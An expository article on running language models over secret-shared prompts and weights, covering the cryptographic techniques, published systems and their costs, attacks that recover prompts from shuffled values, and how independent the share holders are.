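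Triples also make it possible to work with only two holders. The rule n ≥ 2T + 1 does not apply here because it covers holders who start with nothing but their shares, and these holders also have triples. The triples often come from a dealer, a party that creates them and then leaves. The dealer never sees the prompt, but it knows a, and each holder sees x − a, so a dealer who colludes with either holder can read everything. The two holders can instead create the triples themselves using encryption, but then the secrecy depends on the encryption being hard to break.

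### Fractions

Weights and activations are mostly fractions, but a finite field contains only whole numbers. The usual solution is fixed-point encoding, in which the software multiplies every number by a power of two and rounds. With a multiplier of 16, 1.5 becomes 24 and 2.25 becomes 36. Negative numbers occupy the upper half of the range, so 96 stands for −1 modulo 97.

Multiplying two scaled numbers also multiplies their scales. The product of 24 and 36 is 864, which is 3.375 × 256 rather than 3.375 × 16. *HawkEye* (2025) gives the general rule that each product has twice as many fractional bits as it should, so the holders have to cut off the extra bits. In this example, they divide by 16 and get 54. Without this step, the numbers would soon exceed the prime and wrap around.

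Dividing a shared number is harder than multiplying it. If each holder multiplied its share by the inverse of 16, the result would be right only for secrets that are multiples of 16. For any other secret it would be an unrelated number in the field. Instead, the holders add a prepared random number r to the secret, reveal the total and cut off its last bits. They then subtract r shortened by the same number of bits, which they also hold in shared form, and correct for any wrap-around. *NOMAI* (2026) does this with primes that are one less than a power of two, where cutting off bits is especially simple, and saves work by truncating once after several multiplications. So even a layer with public weights usually ends with some communication, although the matrix multiplication needs none.

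Designers accept some loss of accuracy from fixed-point arithmetic because floating-point arithmetic, which ordinary AI hardware uses, is still slow on shares. The loss is small. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) compared five language models in ordinary floating-point and fixed-point arithmetic. Test scores changed by at most 0.59 points, and rose more often than they fell.

### One layer of a transformer

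Modern language models are transformers, and on ordinary hardware matrix multiplications take most of the effort of running them. When the model computes on shares, the steps between those multiplications take most of the effort instead, as Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) explain in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, a review of 62 systems. Those steps take many rounds of messages between the holders, while a matrix multiplication takes at most one.

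Before the first layer, the model looks up each token's row of numbers in a table. The holders cannot look up the row directly, because knowing its position would reveal the token. They can instead multiply the whole table by the token's one-hot vector, whose zeros cancel every row except the right one. If the table is public, this requires no messages between them, but they have to process all 100,000 or so rows for every token.

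Attention is the part of the layer that lets each token draw on others. The holders multiply each token's row by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. They then multiply queries by keys to score how relevant each token is to the others. Both the queries and the keys depend on the prompt, so the holders are multiplying secrets together even when the weights are public. A prompt of 128 tokens has 16,384 query-key pairs, and the number grows with the square of the prompt's length.

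The softmax function turns the scores s₁, s₂, … into positive weights that add up to 1 by dividing each exponential e^sᵢ by the sum of all of them. To keep the exponentials within range, the holders first subtract the largest score from every score, and they have to compare scores to find it. Comparisons are awkward because the size of a share is unrelated to the size of the secret. The holders can split numbers into shared bits and compare those, using many small multiplications, or they can use function secret sharing, as Ma and colleagues do.

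Function secret sharing splits a test into keys that each holder can apply separately. Suppose two holders want to test whether a secret number is below 10 without either learning the answer. They add a random number that a dealer has prepared and neither of them knows, say 60, and reveal only the total. If the secret is 5, they see 65. The secret is below 10 exactly when the total is between 60 and 69, but knowing that range would reveal the random number and therefore the secret. The dealer therefore splits the range test into two keys, neither of which reveals the range. Each holder applies its key to 65 and gets one share of the yes-or-no answer, without exchanging any more messages.

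This is fast, but the keys are secure only against attackers with limited computing power, so a system that uses them loses the information-theoretic guarantee that Shamir's scheme provides for the stored prompt.

The holders still have to compute the exponentials and division in softmax, which they approximate with additions and multiplications. In an older system called Sigma, these took 223 of the 356 milliseconds needed for softmax in BERT-base, a small language model. Ma and colleagues cut that to 49 milliseconds. Finding the largest score then became the slowest part, at 77 of 160 milliseconds.

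The holders use the softmax weights to take a weighted average of the values, which again requires multiplying secrets. They then multiply the result by another weight matrix and add it to the layer's input. Each holder can do this addition on its own shares, without communicating with the others.

The second half of the layer has two more weight matrices with an activation function between them. A common choice is GELU, a smooth curve that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. The holders divide the curve into intervals and approximate it with a simple polynomial in each. They must not learn which interval a number falls in, since that would reveal its approximate size. In Ma and colleagues' system, they therefore use a second pair of keys to get shares of the right polynomial's coefficients.

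Finally, normalisation rescales each row so that the numbers keep a standard spread. The holders can compute the mean with a simple sum, but they also have to square secret values and approximate division by a square root.

| Step | Weights known to all holders | Weights shared |
|---|---|---|
| Token lookup with a one-hot vector | No messages | One round |
| Multiplying by a weight matrix | No messages | One round |
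| Queries × keys, and weights × values | One round each | One round each |
| Adding the layer's input | No messages | No messages |
| Cutting off surplus fractional bits | Messages after most products | Messages after most products |
| Softmax, GELU, normalisation | Several rounds each | Several rounds each |

Each round adds a delay because the holders have to wait for each other's messages before continuing. The delay may be negligible between two computers in the same building, but it is tens of milliseconds between companies in different countries. Designers therefore concentrate on the steps in the last row, and often simplify them. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 40 approximate parts of the model, 14 change its design and seven reproduce it exactly. The user may therefore get a slightly different answer than the original model would have given.

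### When the weights are secret too

"Public" weights need only be known to the holders, but each holder needs a complete copy, which the model's owner may refuse to provide. The owner can instead split the weights into shares, as the user does with the prompt. In Das and colleagues' review, 49 systems protect both the input and the model. These systems usually hide the model's weights from the holders, but not its design or the sizes of its matrices.

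Every multiplication by a weight matrix then becomes a multiplication of secrets. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns requires about 16.8 million products per token, but the holders can add up the products before reducing the degree, so they reduce it only 4,096 times. With three holders, this means sending 24,576 numbers, whereas public weights would require sending none. Each holder must also store a share of every weight, which takes as much space as the weight itself in fixed-point form.

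The same threshold now protects both the prompts and the model. With three holders and T = 1, any two can collude to recover both.

### Choosing the next token

After the last layer, the holders multiply by one more matrix, which gives them shares of a score for every token in the vocabulary. They can send these to the programmer's computer, which rebuilds the scores, chooses a token, splits it into shares and sends them back for the next step. This is simple, but the computer must receive about 100,000 numbers from each holder for every token of the answer. It also sees all the scores, which reveal more about the model than the chosen token would.

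The holders can also choose the token themselves without learning which one it is. To find the highest score, they compare the scores in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, which takes 17 stages for 100,000 candidates. To vary the answers, they can first add shared random numbers to the scores. They end up with shares of the winning token's number, which they feed directly into the next round of the model.

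To reveal the token only to the user, every holder sends its share to the user alone. Ben-Or and colleagues' procedure leaves the final polynomial random except for its value at 0, which is the token. The user therefore learns the token from the complete set of shares but nothing about the intermediate results.

The holders repeat the process for each token. They learn how many tokens they produce, and they have to learn when the answer has ended unless they keep generating to a fixed length. In principle, they could run a misuse classifier on the shares in the same way, since a classifier uses the same kinds of arithmetic.

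### Packing several blocks into one polynomial

With ordinary Shamir sharing, each holder does as much arithmetic as a single server would do on the unhidden data, because it has one share of every number. Adding more holders does not reduce the work each one does. Coded computing avoids this by putting several secrets into one polynomial.

Suppose a user wants to square 5 and 7 modulo 97 without revealing either number to any single holder. The user's computer chooses a random number, say 10, and forms the polynomial 5 + 2x + 10x(x − 1), which equals 5 at x = 0 and 7 at x = 1. It sends each of five holders the polynomial's value at a different integer x from 2 to 6, and each holder squares its value.

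| Holder's point | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 29 | 71 | 36 | 21 | 26 |
| Square of the share | 65 | 94 | 35 | 53 | 94 |

The squares lie on a polynomial of degree 4, so five points determine it. Its value at x = 0 is 25, which is 5², and its value at x = 1 is 5·65 − 10·94 + 10·35 − 5·53 + 94 = −436, or 49 modulo 97, which is 7². Five holders each square one number here, whereas ordinary sharing would have three holders each square two. A single holder still learns nothing, because the random term could have given its share any value.

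*Lagrange Coded Computing* (2018) generalises this to K blocks of data and any polynomial function f. The number of holders N has to satisfy

(K + T − 1) · deg f + S + 2A + 1 ≤ N,

where S is the number of holders that may fail to answer and A the number that may return false results. In the example, K = 2, T = 1 and deg f = 2, which gives N = 5. With a single block and no faults, a multiplication needs 2T + 1 holders, as before.

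The saving can be larger for matrices. *CAT and DOG* (Hofmeister, Bitar and Wachter-Zeh, 2025) cuts each of two secret matrices in half and protects them from any two colluding holders. It uses ten holders that each do a quarter of the original multiplication, so the total work is two and a half times the original. Ordinary sharing with T = 2 would use five holders that each do the whole multiplication, or five times the original work. He and colleagues give a formula by which dividing the job into four parts and running the 1988 protocol on each would take 20 holders. Their own scheme needs at most 11.

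Packing requires finding ten organisations that will not collude instead of five. These schemes also compute only one polynomial at a time, while a transformer has softmax between its matrices. If the user's computer collected the results after every matrix, computed the softmax and packed everything again, it would be doing much of the model's work. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) instead lets the holders run a neural network on packed shares among themselves. They need special versions of steps such as truncation, because they must shorten each packed number without disturbing the others.

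### Real numbers instead of a finite field

Analog coded computing applies the same idea directly to real or complex numbers. This avoids fixed-point encoding and suits ordinary AI hardware, but it gives up perfect secrecy. A random number can be equally likely to take every possible value in a finite field, but not over the real numbers, because their range has no end. If the added noise is usually around 10 and a holder sees 1,000, the secret is probably close to 1,000.

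Adding more noise can make the leak small. *Balancing Privacy and Robustness in Coded Computing Under Profiled Workers* (Borah, Harshan and Sharma, 2026) derives an upper limit on the mutual information between the data and what T colluding holders see. The limit is roughly proportional to Ty²/σ², where y is the largest possible size of a data value and σ measures the strength of the noise. Ten times as much noise therefore lowers the limit about a hundredfold, though no amount of noise lowers it to zero.

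Noise also reduces accuracy, because computers store real numbers with a fixed number of digits. The common 32-bit format holds about seven, so adding noise of around a million to a number leaves only about one digit after the decimal point. Sharma, Borah and Harshan (2026) show in *Basis Selection For Analog Coded Computing Under Differential Privacy Constraints* that a better choice of polynomials substantially reduces the error at the same level of privacy.

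They measure that level with differential privacy, which limits how much a change in one input can affect what an observer sees. Its simplest form lets such a change multiply the probability of any observation by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy, and ε = 0 means perfect secrecy.

With at least 2T + 1 holders and unlimited numerical precision, real-number schemes can return the exact product with an arbitrarily small ε, as Hu and Cadambe noted in their earlier paper. With fewer holders, more privacy means less accuracy. Their 2026 paper gives the best possible trade-off for schemes that add noise, use a single round and combine the outputs linearly. For two independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, two holders and T = 1, its formula gives a mean squared error of about 0.64 at ε = 1. Always guessing zero would give an error of 1, so the result is nearly useless. At ε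 = 5 the error falls to about 0.004, but an observation can then be up to 148 times as likely under one input as under another.

Even a reasonably small ε can overstate how well a prompt is protected. Sharma and colleagues' guarantee covers a change to a single number in the data, but a large model represents each token by thousands of numbers. Replacing one word changes all of them at once, and the small leaks add up. A system meant to keep prompts unreadable is therefore safer with a finite field, even though truncation then takes the holders extra time and messages.

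## How fast and how private are the systems that have been built?

Researchers have run real language models on shares, but only slowly and with fairly small models. According to Das and colleagues, the largest model to run under full cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters. That was in 2024, and nobody had beaten it by July 2026, although the largest ordinary models had passed a trillion. Two newer systems ran larger models, but one used a 16.4-billion-parameter model that uses only about 2.8 billion parameters for any one token, and the other ran a 70-billion-parameter model with only part of the computation encrypted.

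The speeds that different teams report are hard to compare. Some teams time a single prompt while others average over a batch, some use a local network while others use a slow one, and some leave out the preparation before the prompt arrives. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs among the 62 systems they studied and found only one with directly comparable results. Those results were comparable because one team had rebuilt the other's system to test against it. Better cryptography contributed to the gains in 49 of the 62 papers, but always alongside another change, such as a different model or different hardware. The figures in this section therefore show rough scale and are too inconsistent to rank the systems.

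### From BERT to Llama

New systems are usually compared with MPCFormer and PUMA, both from 2023. MPCFormer splits the data between two servers, replaces the functions that are slow to compute on shares with simpler ones, and trains the simplified model to imitate the original. PUMA splits the data among three servers, and no single server learns anything about it. In *Cascade* (2025), Thomas, Zahran and colleagues timed both on BERT-base, a model with 110 million parameters, using a 128-token prompt and a wide-area network. MPCFormer took 55 seconds and sent 12.1 GB of data, while PUMA took 34 seconds and sent 10.8 GB. The same model took 0.09 seconds without protection.

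PUMA was the first of these systems to run a model with 7 billion parameters, LLaMA-7B. On a fast local network, it took 164 seconds and 2.1 GB of data to add one token to an answer. Longer prompts take much longer. Thomas and colleagues report about 55 minutes for a single pass of a 128-token prompt through Llama-2-7B.

Sigma, the 2024 system that set the 13-billion-parameter record, runs on graphics processors and uses function secret sharing with two holders and a dealer. A pass took 23 seconds and sent 12 GB of data for a 7-billion-parameter model, and took 38 seconds and sent 19 GB for the 13-billion one. These times exclude the dealer's work before the prompt arrives. For each pass, the dealer has to create and deliver 255 GB of keys for the smaller model or 419 GB for the larger.

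Systems can work without the dealer, but their published figures are worse. BumbleBee, which combines secret sharing with homomorphic encryption, needs only two parties, but it took 832 seconds and 5.6 GB per token. Some of that difference comes from hardware, since BumbleBee ran on ordinary processors.

### FuseFSS

Ma and colleagues built FuseFSS (June 2026) to improve directly on Sigma. It keeps Sigma's two holders and dealer, so T is still 1, and it assumes both holders follow the procedure. By default, the holders know the model's weights and only the prompt is secret.

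Sigma has a separately designed procedure for each nonlinear function, while FuseFSS generates all of these procedures from one pattern. Compared with Sigma, this cut running time on BERT and GPT models by 19–33%, data sent by 9–16% and key size by 20–24%. On Llama models, it cut running time by about 5–18%.

| Model | Prompt length (tokens) | Time per pass | Data sent per holder | One-time keys |
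|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 128 | 1.1 s | 0.8 GB | 12 GB |
| GPT-Neo | 128 | 5.1 s | 3.9 GB | 66 GB |
| LLaMA-7B | 64 | 8.9 s | Not reported | 134 GB |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 6.2 s | Not reported | 83 GB |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 10.6 s | Not reported | 160 GB |

Ma and colleagues pad every step to a fixed size to close a leak. Without padding, the number of comparisons in a step could depend on the random number that hides a value, which would reveal something about the value to the holders. Padding raised the time for one GELU step in BERT-base from 0.26 to 1.01 milliseconds.

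The accuracy tests that showed little loss from fixed-point arithmetic covered only the BERT and GPT models. Ma and colleagues did not publish the same comparison for Llama.

The times in the table assume a very fast connection between the holders. Ma and colleagues estimated times for slower networks by adding the time needed to send the data and the delay for each round of messages. BERT-base's time rises from 1.1 seconds to 3.4 seconds on a local network, and to 9.9 seconds on a network that carries 400 MB a second with a 4-millisecond round trip. These estimates imply about 1,100 rounds of messages. If the holders were far enough apart for a 40-millisecond round trip, they would spend about 45 seconds waiting for messages when running BERT-base, and Llama-3.1-8B is about seventy times larger than that model.

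The keys are a separate problem because the holders can use each set only once. Sending 160 GB of keys over a 9.4-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than two minutes, although the dealer can send them before the prompt arrives.

A chatbot also has to run the model again for every token of its answer. The Llama-3.1-8B figures rise almost linearly with prompt length, and extrapolating to a single token gives about 5 seconds and 59 GB of keys. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take about 16 minutes and use nearly 12 terabytes of keys. These estimates are too low, because computing each new token also involves all the tokens before it.

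### More than three holders

PUMA, Sigma and FuseFSS each protect against only one curious holder. A hospital that worries about two companies colluding needs a higher T, which Shamir's scheme can provide. *SSNet* (2024) describes neural networks that run on Shamir shares of both the input and the model, using the minimum of 2T + 1 holders.

*High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the largest groups, with between 11 and 63 holders. It used packed Shamir shares, which reduce the data each holder sends but also lower T. Eleven holders can tolerate five colluders with ordinary Shamir shares, four if they pack two values together, and three if they pack three.

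Zhang and colleagues' largest neural network was VGG16, which recognises objects in images. With 11 holders and T = 4, classifying one small picture took 55 seconds on a local network. It took 13 minutes on a simulated wide-area network with a 40-millisecond round trip and 100 megabits a second, and each holder sent about 2.3 GB. An earlier system without packing was faster on that simulated network, at 10 minutes. Packing helps more in larger groups because each polynomial can hold more values. With 63 holders and T = 20, each holder sent 0.7 GB, but classifying the picture took 139 seconds on the local network.

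These are image networks, and a search found no large language model running on Shamir shares among more than three holders. Das and colleagues' review includes two multi-party designs for language models, SecureGPT and SMASH, which may be exceptions. Only four of the 62 systems in the review are secure against malicious holders, who may break the rules, while 55 assume semi-honest holders.

### Shuffled values

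Some designers tried to gain speed by giving up the proof of secrecy for part of the computation. Functions such as GELU treat each number separately, so the order of the numbers does not matter. The parties can therefore shuffle the model's internal values, let one server compute the function on the readable numbers, and put the results back in order. With this approach, *PermLLM* reported about 3 seconds per token for ChatGLM-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, over a wide-area network.

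Shuffling changes the order of the numbers but not their values, which turned out to be distinctive enough to identify the text. It had seemed safe because there are far too many possible orders to try. In *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference* (2025), Pal, Choi and colleagues calculate that 1,000 numbers can be in about 10²⁵⁶⁷ different orders. *Hidden No More*, the same group's paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes an attack that recovers prompts almost perfectly when the model's weights are public. The attack also works against several defences that add noise.

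Pal and colleagues tested the attack on 50-token prompts with Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models. It recovered nearly all the prompts word for word, typically in under two minutes each. PermLLM shuffles the values in two ways at once, which slightly lowered the share of perfect reconstructions. The attack still recovered much of the text in the prompts it didn't reconstruct perfectly. Two other systems, STIP and Centaur, had the same weakness.

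Later attempts at shuffling have also failed. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes an attack on KV-Cloak, which scrambles the keys and values a model stores while generating an answer. In tests on eleven models with up to 32 billion parameters, the attack recovered every token, though not necessarily in the right order. It identified sensitive values correctly 97.5% of the time. Das and colleagues also mention a 2026 attack that recovers the model's weights from a shuffling scheme, so shuffling can expose the provider's model as well as the user's prompt.

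A 2025 design called Fission keeps the shuffling but adds a separate group of evaluator nodes. The holders do the matrix multiplications on shares, then send the shuffled values to the evaluators for the nonlinear steps. Each evaluator receives only some of the values. This exposes less to an attacker, but no theorem like Shamir's shows that those values reveal nothing, and evaluators who collude can combine their values.

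### Cascade

Pal, Thomas and their colleagues proposed a replacement for shuffling, called Cascade. It splits the prompt by position, so each machine works on readable data for only some of the tokens. This works because most of a transformer's arithmetic handles each token separately. Attention is the exception, so Cascade adds machines that each compare one group of tokens with another. The results match those of the ordinary model, with no loss of accuracy from approximations.

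Thomas and colleagues state that Cascade lacks the kind of security proof that secret sharing offers. They rely on two kinds of evidence instead. First, their own attack has to guess every missing token between the ones a machine can see, and guessing five at once in a model with 256,000 possible tokens could take about 10²⁷ passes through the model. Second, they trained a language model to fill in the gaps and scored its guesses from 0 to 1 by how much of the wording matched the original. The score was 0.70 with four machines that each saw every fourth token, and 0.22 with eight machines that each saw eight tokens in a row out of every 64.

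The score measures how well attackers can reconstruct the rest of the prompt from the tokens they receive, so a low score does not mean that the secret is safe. Eight tokens in a row can contain a patient's name and diagnosis, and the machine that receives them can read them. In Shamir's scheme, by contrast, a single holder cannot read even one token.

Cascade's analysis also assumes that the machines do not share what they see. Each machine that joins a colluding group gives it more readable tokens and shortens the gaps between them. The machines that handle attention leak more than the others because each sees two groups of tokens. Splitting the groups four ways reduces this leak to about the level of the other machines, but a setup with eight main machines then has up to 1,024 separate attention jobs. A company that runs many of these jobs on its own servers could collect a large part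 of the prompt.

Cascade is fast. With eight main machines, it ran BERT-base in 0.74 seconds and sent 0.08 GB of data, compared with PUMA's 34 seconds and 10.8 GB. A 128-token prompt took 12.7 seconds on Llama-2-7B and 22.7 seconds on Llama-2-13B. But Thomas and colleagues measured the Llama times with only two main machines and no further splitting. In that setup, the machine that compares the two groups receives data derived from every token in the prompt, so these times do not show how fast a private version would be. FuseFSS now runs Llama models in a similar time and comes with a proof, although it needs a dealer, very large keys and a fast network.

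### Hiding only part of the prompt

Another way to save time is to protect only some details of a prompt. *SharedRequest* (Mai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) hides the real prompt among altered copies. If a user asks for recommended restaurants in Britain, the provider also receives the same question about other places. It answers all of them without knowing which is real, and the user keeps only the relevant answer.

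A second company, the noise sampler, collects questions from many users, groups those with the same basic instruction and mixes in the altered versions. Users encrypt their private details so that only the provider can read them, and the sampler removes the link between each prompt and the person who sent it. Sharing the altered prompts among users reduced the cost of queries by a factor of up to 5.6 compared with sending them separately. The method works with any hosted model, because the provider runs the model as usual and does not have to reveal its weights.

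The provider can still read the basic instruction and every version of the details. Mai and colleagues prove a form of differential privacy, but only for the details that the user marks as private and only among the plausible alternatives. Their basic design assumes that the sampler and the provider do not collude, though they describe an extension that uses more servers to protect against stronger attackers. The design suits short, common questions better than the hospital's notes, because few other users will send a prompt that matches a patient's history, and the history may identify the patient even if the name is hidden. *Ask in the Crowd* (2026) also combines shuffling with dummy prompts to give a differential privacy guarantee.

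*Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* describes a defence that also gives partial protection, by limiting what a server can learn from activations. The user's device runs the first four layers and passes the activations through a narrow bottleneck trained to discard as much of the wording as possible. This added less than 9% to the delay on models with up to 13 billion parameters. No second company is involved, so collusion is not an issue.

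The paper also shows that a defence can easily look better than it is when it is tested only against the attacker it was trained against. The researchers trained an alternative defence, which adjusts the activations without a bottleneck, against an attacking program, and that attacker's success fell to about 50%. But a new attacker trained on the same protected activations recovered more than 85% of the tokens, so the activations still contained the information.

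For the bottleneck version, the paper gives an upper limit on any attacker's chance of recovering the whole prompt exactly:

P(exact recovery) ≤ (I + 1) / log₂(number of possible prompts),

where I is the mutual information between the prompt and the activations, in bits. For 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, the denominator is about 1,500 if every combination is equally likely. A leak of 750 bits would then limit exact recovery to about 50%. But an attacker may not need the whole prompt. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) reports tests of a defence that blends each activation with a decoy. Attackers recovered at most 1.5% of documents exactly, yet they still recovered 83–91% of the tokens, which is easily enough to understand most texts.

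### The cost compared with ordinary inference

The table lists the main systems. The figures for PUMA and Sigma come from Das and colleagues, and the rest come from the systems' designers.

| System | Basis for its privacy | Collusion it tolerates | Largest model tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | Proof | One of three holders | LLaMA-7B | 164 s and 2.1 GB per token |
| Sigma | Proof against attackers with limited computing power | One of two holders, without the dealer | 13 billion parameters | 38 s, 19 GB and 419 GB of keys per pass |
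| FuseFSS | Same as Sigma | Same as Sigma | Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 s and 160 GB of keys per 64-token pass |
| Zhang and colleagues' packed shares | Proof | 4 of 11 holders, or 20 of 63 | VGG16, an image network | 55 s per image with 11 holders on a local network |
| PermLLM | Shuffling, since broken | None | ChatGLM-6B | 3 s per token |
| Cascade | Tests against known attacks | Not analysed | Llama-2-13B, in a weak setting | 22.7 s per 128-token pass |
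| SharedRequest | Differential privacy for chosen details | None between sampler and provider | Works with any hosted model | Extra prompts, shared among users |
| Bottleneck on the user's device | Estimated limit on the leak | Only one server | LLaMA-2-13B | Under 9% extra delay |

Ordinary hardware produces a token from a 70-billion-parameter model in tens of milliseconds. By the estimate above, FuseFSS needs roughly 5 seconds per token for a model about a ninth of that size. That makes it at least fifty times slower, not counting the time added by the keys or by a realistic distance between the holders.

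Das and colleagues project that a protected 70-billion-parameter model would take about 115 seconds per token with Sigma's method, 27 minutes with PUMA's and more than two hours with BumbleBee's. A 300-token answer would take more than nine hours with Sigma's method, compared with about ten seconds on ordinary hardware. The dealer would also have to supply 1.4 terabytes of keys for each pass, which would take about 20 minutes to send over a 9.4-gigabit connection.

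At that size, the holders would exchange 18 to 58 GB for every token, depending on the method. A 100-megabit connection would take 24 to 77 minutes to carry that much data, so faster processors alone would not solve the problem. Trusted execution environments avoid most of this slowdown, but they require trusting the hardware.

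## Who would hold the shares, and what would stop them colluding?

Shamir's theorem guarantees that T holders learn nothing about a prompt from their shares, but it doesn't prevent a larger group from pooling shares to rebuild the prompt. If an AI provider rents five servers and runs them all as the holders, it has every share and can rebuild any prompt, so users must rely on its promise not to look. Users would find this arrangement hard to detect, because one company can control the machines behind five different web addresses.

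A company that runs all the servers can still separate them by using protected hardware from different platforms. *P²RAG* (2026), a design for searching private documents, cites the messenger Signal, which does this so that users don't have to trust a single manufacturer. Users then rely on the hardware instead of on independent operators.

*P²RAG* also repeats the usual reasons to expect that separate companies won't collude, which Microsoft researchers listed in 2011. Collusion may be physically impossible, too expensive, illegal or against the companies' business interests, and hackers who break into different systems may be unable to coordinate. Whether any of these reasons applies depends on the companies involved.

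### Operators who already split data

Some services that collect telemetry, the measurements software sends back to its makers, already depend on their operators not colluding. Many use a method that *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) introduced for this purpose. Each user's device splits a measurement into shares for different servers, which add up the shares from many users and reveal only the total. As long as one server is honest, the servers learn almost nothing else about any individual.

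In 2020, Apple, Google and several American organisations used Prio to measure how well COVID-19 exposure alerts on phones were working. They separated the two servers that added up the shares by having different organisations run them, one on Amazon's cloud and the other on Google's (Geoghegan, 2022, *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics*).

The separation was incomplete. Google hosted one server and was also a partner in the project, and phones recognised the servers' encryption keys through a certificate authority that Apple controlled. Connecting the clouds also added risk. A program on Amazon's cloud had to exchange credentials four times before it could read a file on Google's, and a mistake in setting up any of the accounts involved could have created a security hole.

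Firefox now uses a similar system. Its maker, Mozilla, works with the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit behind the web certificate service Let's Encrypt. Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) argues that ISRG would have a strong incentive to refuse if Mozilla asked it to cheat, because ISRG has staked its reputation on running the service honestly. *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* (Jones and Geoghegan, 2026) says that ISRG's service has processed over 4.5 billion reports, and that the hardest barrier was finding an independent organisation willing to run the second server, since "you can't just spin up both aggregators yourself".

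Running that server is cheap, at about $2,000 a month for 100 million reports a week, or roughly $5 per million reports, as Geoghegan and Jones (2026) estimate in *Production Multi-Party Computation via DAP*. A holder for a language model would need data-centre hardware and would exchange gigabytes of data for every token. It would also have shares of whole conversations, which are worth more to a thief than page-loading times.

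### Candidates for holding prompts

The hospital's prompts could be split among several kinds of organisation, each with different weaknesses.

| Possible holder | Independence | Incentive to protect its share | Legal exposure | Shared software and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival cloud companies | They compete, but may sell the same developers' models | Losing business customers | Often the same country's courts | Probably the same program and similar processors |
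| Non-profits | Good, unless an AI company funds them | Reputation is their main asset | Their home courts, perhaps with little money to resist an order | May rent servers from one of the clouds |
| The user's employer | Separate from the provider | Strong against outsiders, but managers may want to read staff prompts | Courts can demand its share | Probably runs a program that the provider wrote |
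| Bodies in different countries | Good, if they have different owners | Varies | One court may not reach enough of them | Probably the same program |

The hospital has the best reason to protect its patients' notes, so it might want to be a holder. With three holders and T = 1, the other two could still rebuild everything without it. Additive sharing would give the hospital a veto because it requires every share. *P²RAG* mentions a similar arrangement at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, which splits the job between its own server and the user's device. But the hospital would then have to do its part of the computation, and two-party systems without a dealer are very slow.

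Spreading the holders across countries makes it harder for one government to obtain enough shares, but the longer distances slow down every round of messages.

Systems that rely on a dealer to create one-time keys need another independent organisation for that job. Ma and colleagues assume a "conceptual" dealer without specifying who it would be. The hospital could create the keys itself, but it would have to upload 160 GB of them for a 64-token pass through Llama-3.1-8B.

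### The developer's objection

The hospital cannot set up such a system for a closed model by itself. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods for hosted models, notes that every cryptographic method it covers requires the provider to run the protocol. The provider may refuse because the holders also need the model's weights.

If every holder has a complete copy of the model, an attacker needs to break into only one of them to steal it. If the attacker has an independent 5% chance of success against each of five holders, the chance of theft is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* similarly argues that, with ordinary hosting, a developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies that store them.

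The developer can avoid this by splitting the weights into shares, as model owners do in the system that *Federated Inference* (2026) describes. But if the developer is one of five holders and T = 2, any three of the other four can rebuild the model without the developer's consent.

A stolen model also undermines abuse monitoring. When Anthropic tightened security for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said that stolen weights could let people use the model without its deployment protections. It introduced more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. It also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights, because a large model is hard to steal over a slow connection.

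Secret sharing would make that limit hard to keep. At 16 bits per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB. Das and colleagues estimate that the holders would exchange 18 to 58 GB per token for a model of this size, which would add up to the size of the model every three to eight tokens. A thief could hide a copy of the weights in that traffic much more easily than in ordinary chatbot answers.

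Most developers would also have to reconcile such an arrangement with their own rules. Every policy reviewed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* commits the developer to protecting the weights of its more dangerous models against increasingly sophisticated thieves. A policy proposal from Anthropic (2026) counts unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident".

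On the other hand, splitting the weights could protect them better than keeping them in one place, because a thief would have to break into several organisations. Existing security is far from perfect. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarises a *Financial Times* report that put both companies at or just below level 3 of 5 on a scale from the research institute RAND, where level 3 should stop criminals but not skilled government hackers. Anthropic disputed the assessment because RAND had no access to its internal systems, although Anthropic's own August risk report put state attackers with novel methods outside the scope of its current safeguards.

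But splitting the weights helps only if the holders fail independently. A government that can use an unknown software flaw to break into one well-defended company may be able to use the same flaw against the others.

### Calculating the risk

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of obtaining each holder's shares in a given year, independently of the others. With n = 5 and T = 2, the attacker needs at least three holders. There are ways to choose three, four or five of them, so the chance is

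10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or about 0.12%.

A single provider with the same security would have a 5% chance of exposure. The 5% is only illustrative, but the calculation shows how much the benefit depends on independence. If there is also a 1% chance of a single event that exposes at least three holders at once, such as a malicious update to the program they all run, the total rises from 0.12% to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012, or about 1.1%, which is more than nine times as high.

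The table repeats the calculation for other groups and shows how often enough holders would be online if each were available 99% of the time, again independently. The basic method for multiplying two shared secrets requires 2T + 1 holders.

| n | T | Holders needed online | Chance of exposure, independent failures | With a 1% common cause | Service available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.73% | 1.7% | 97.0% |
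| 5 | 2 | 5 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 95.1% |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 0.02% | 1.0% | 93.2% |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 0.38% | 1.4% | 99.997% |

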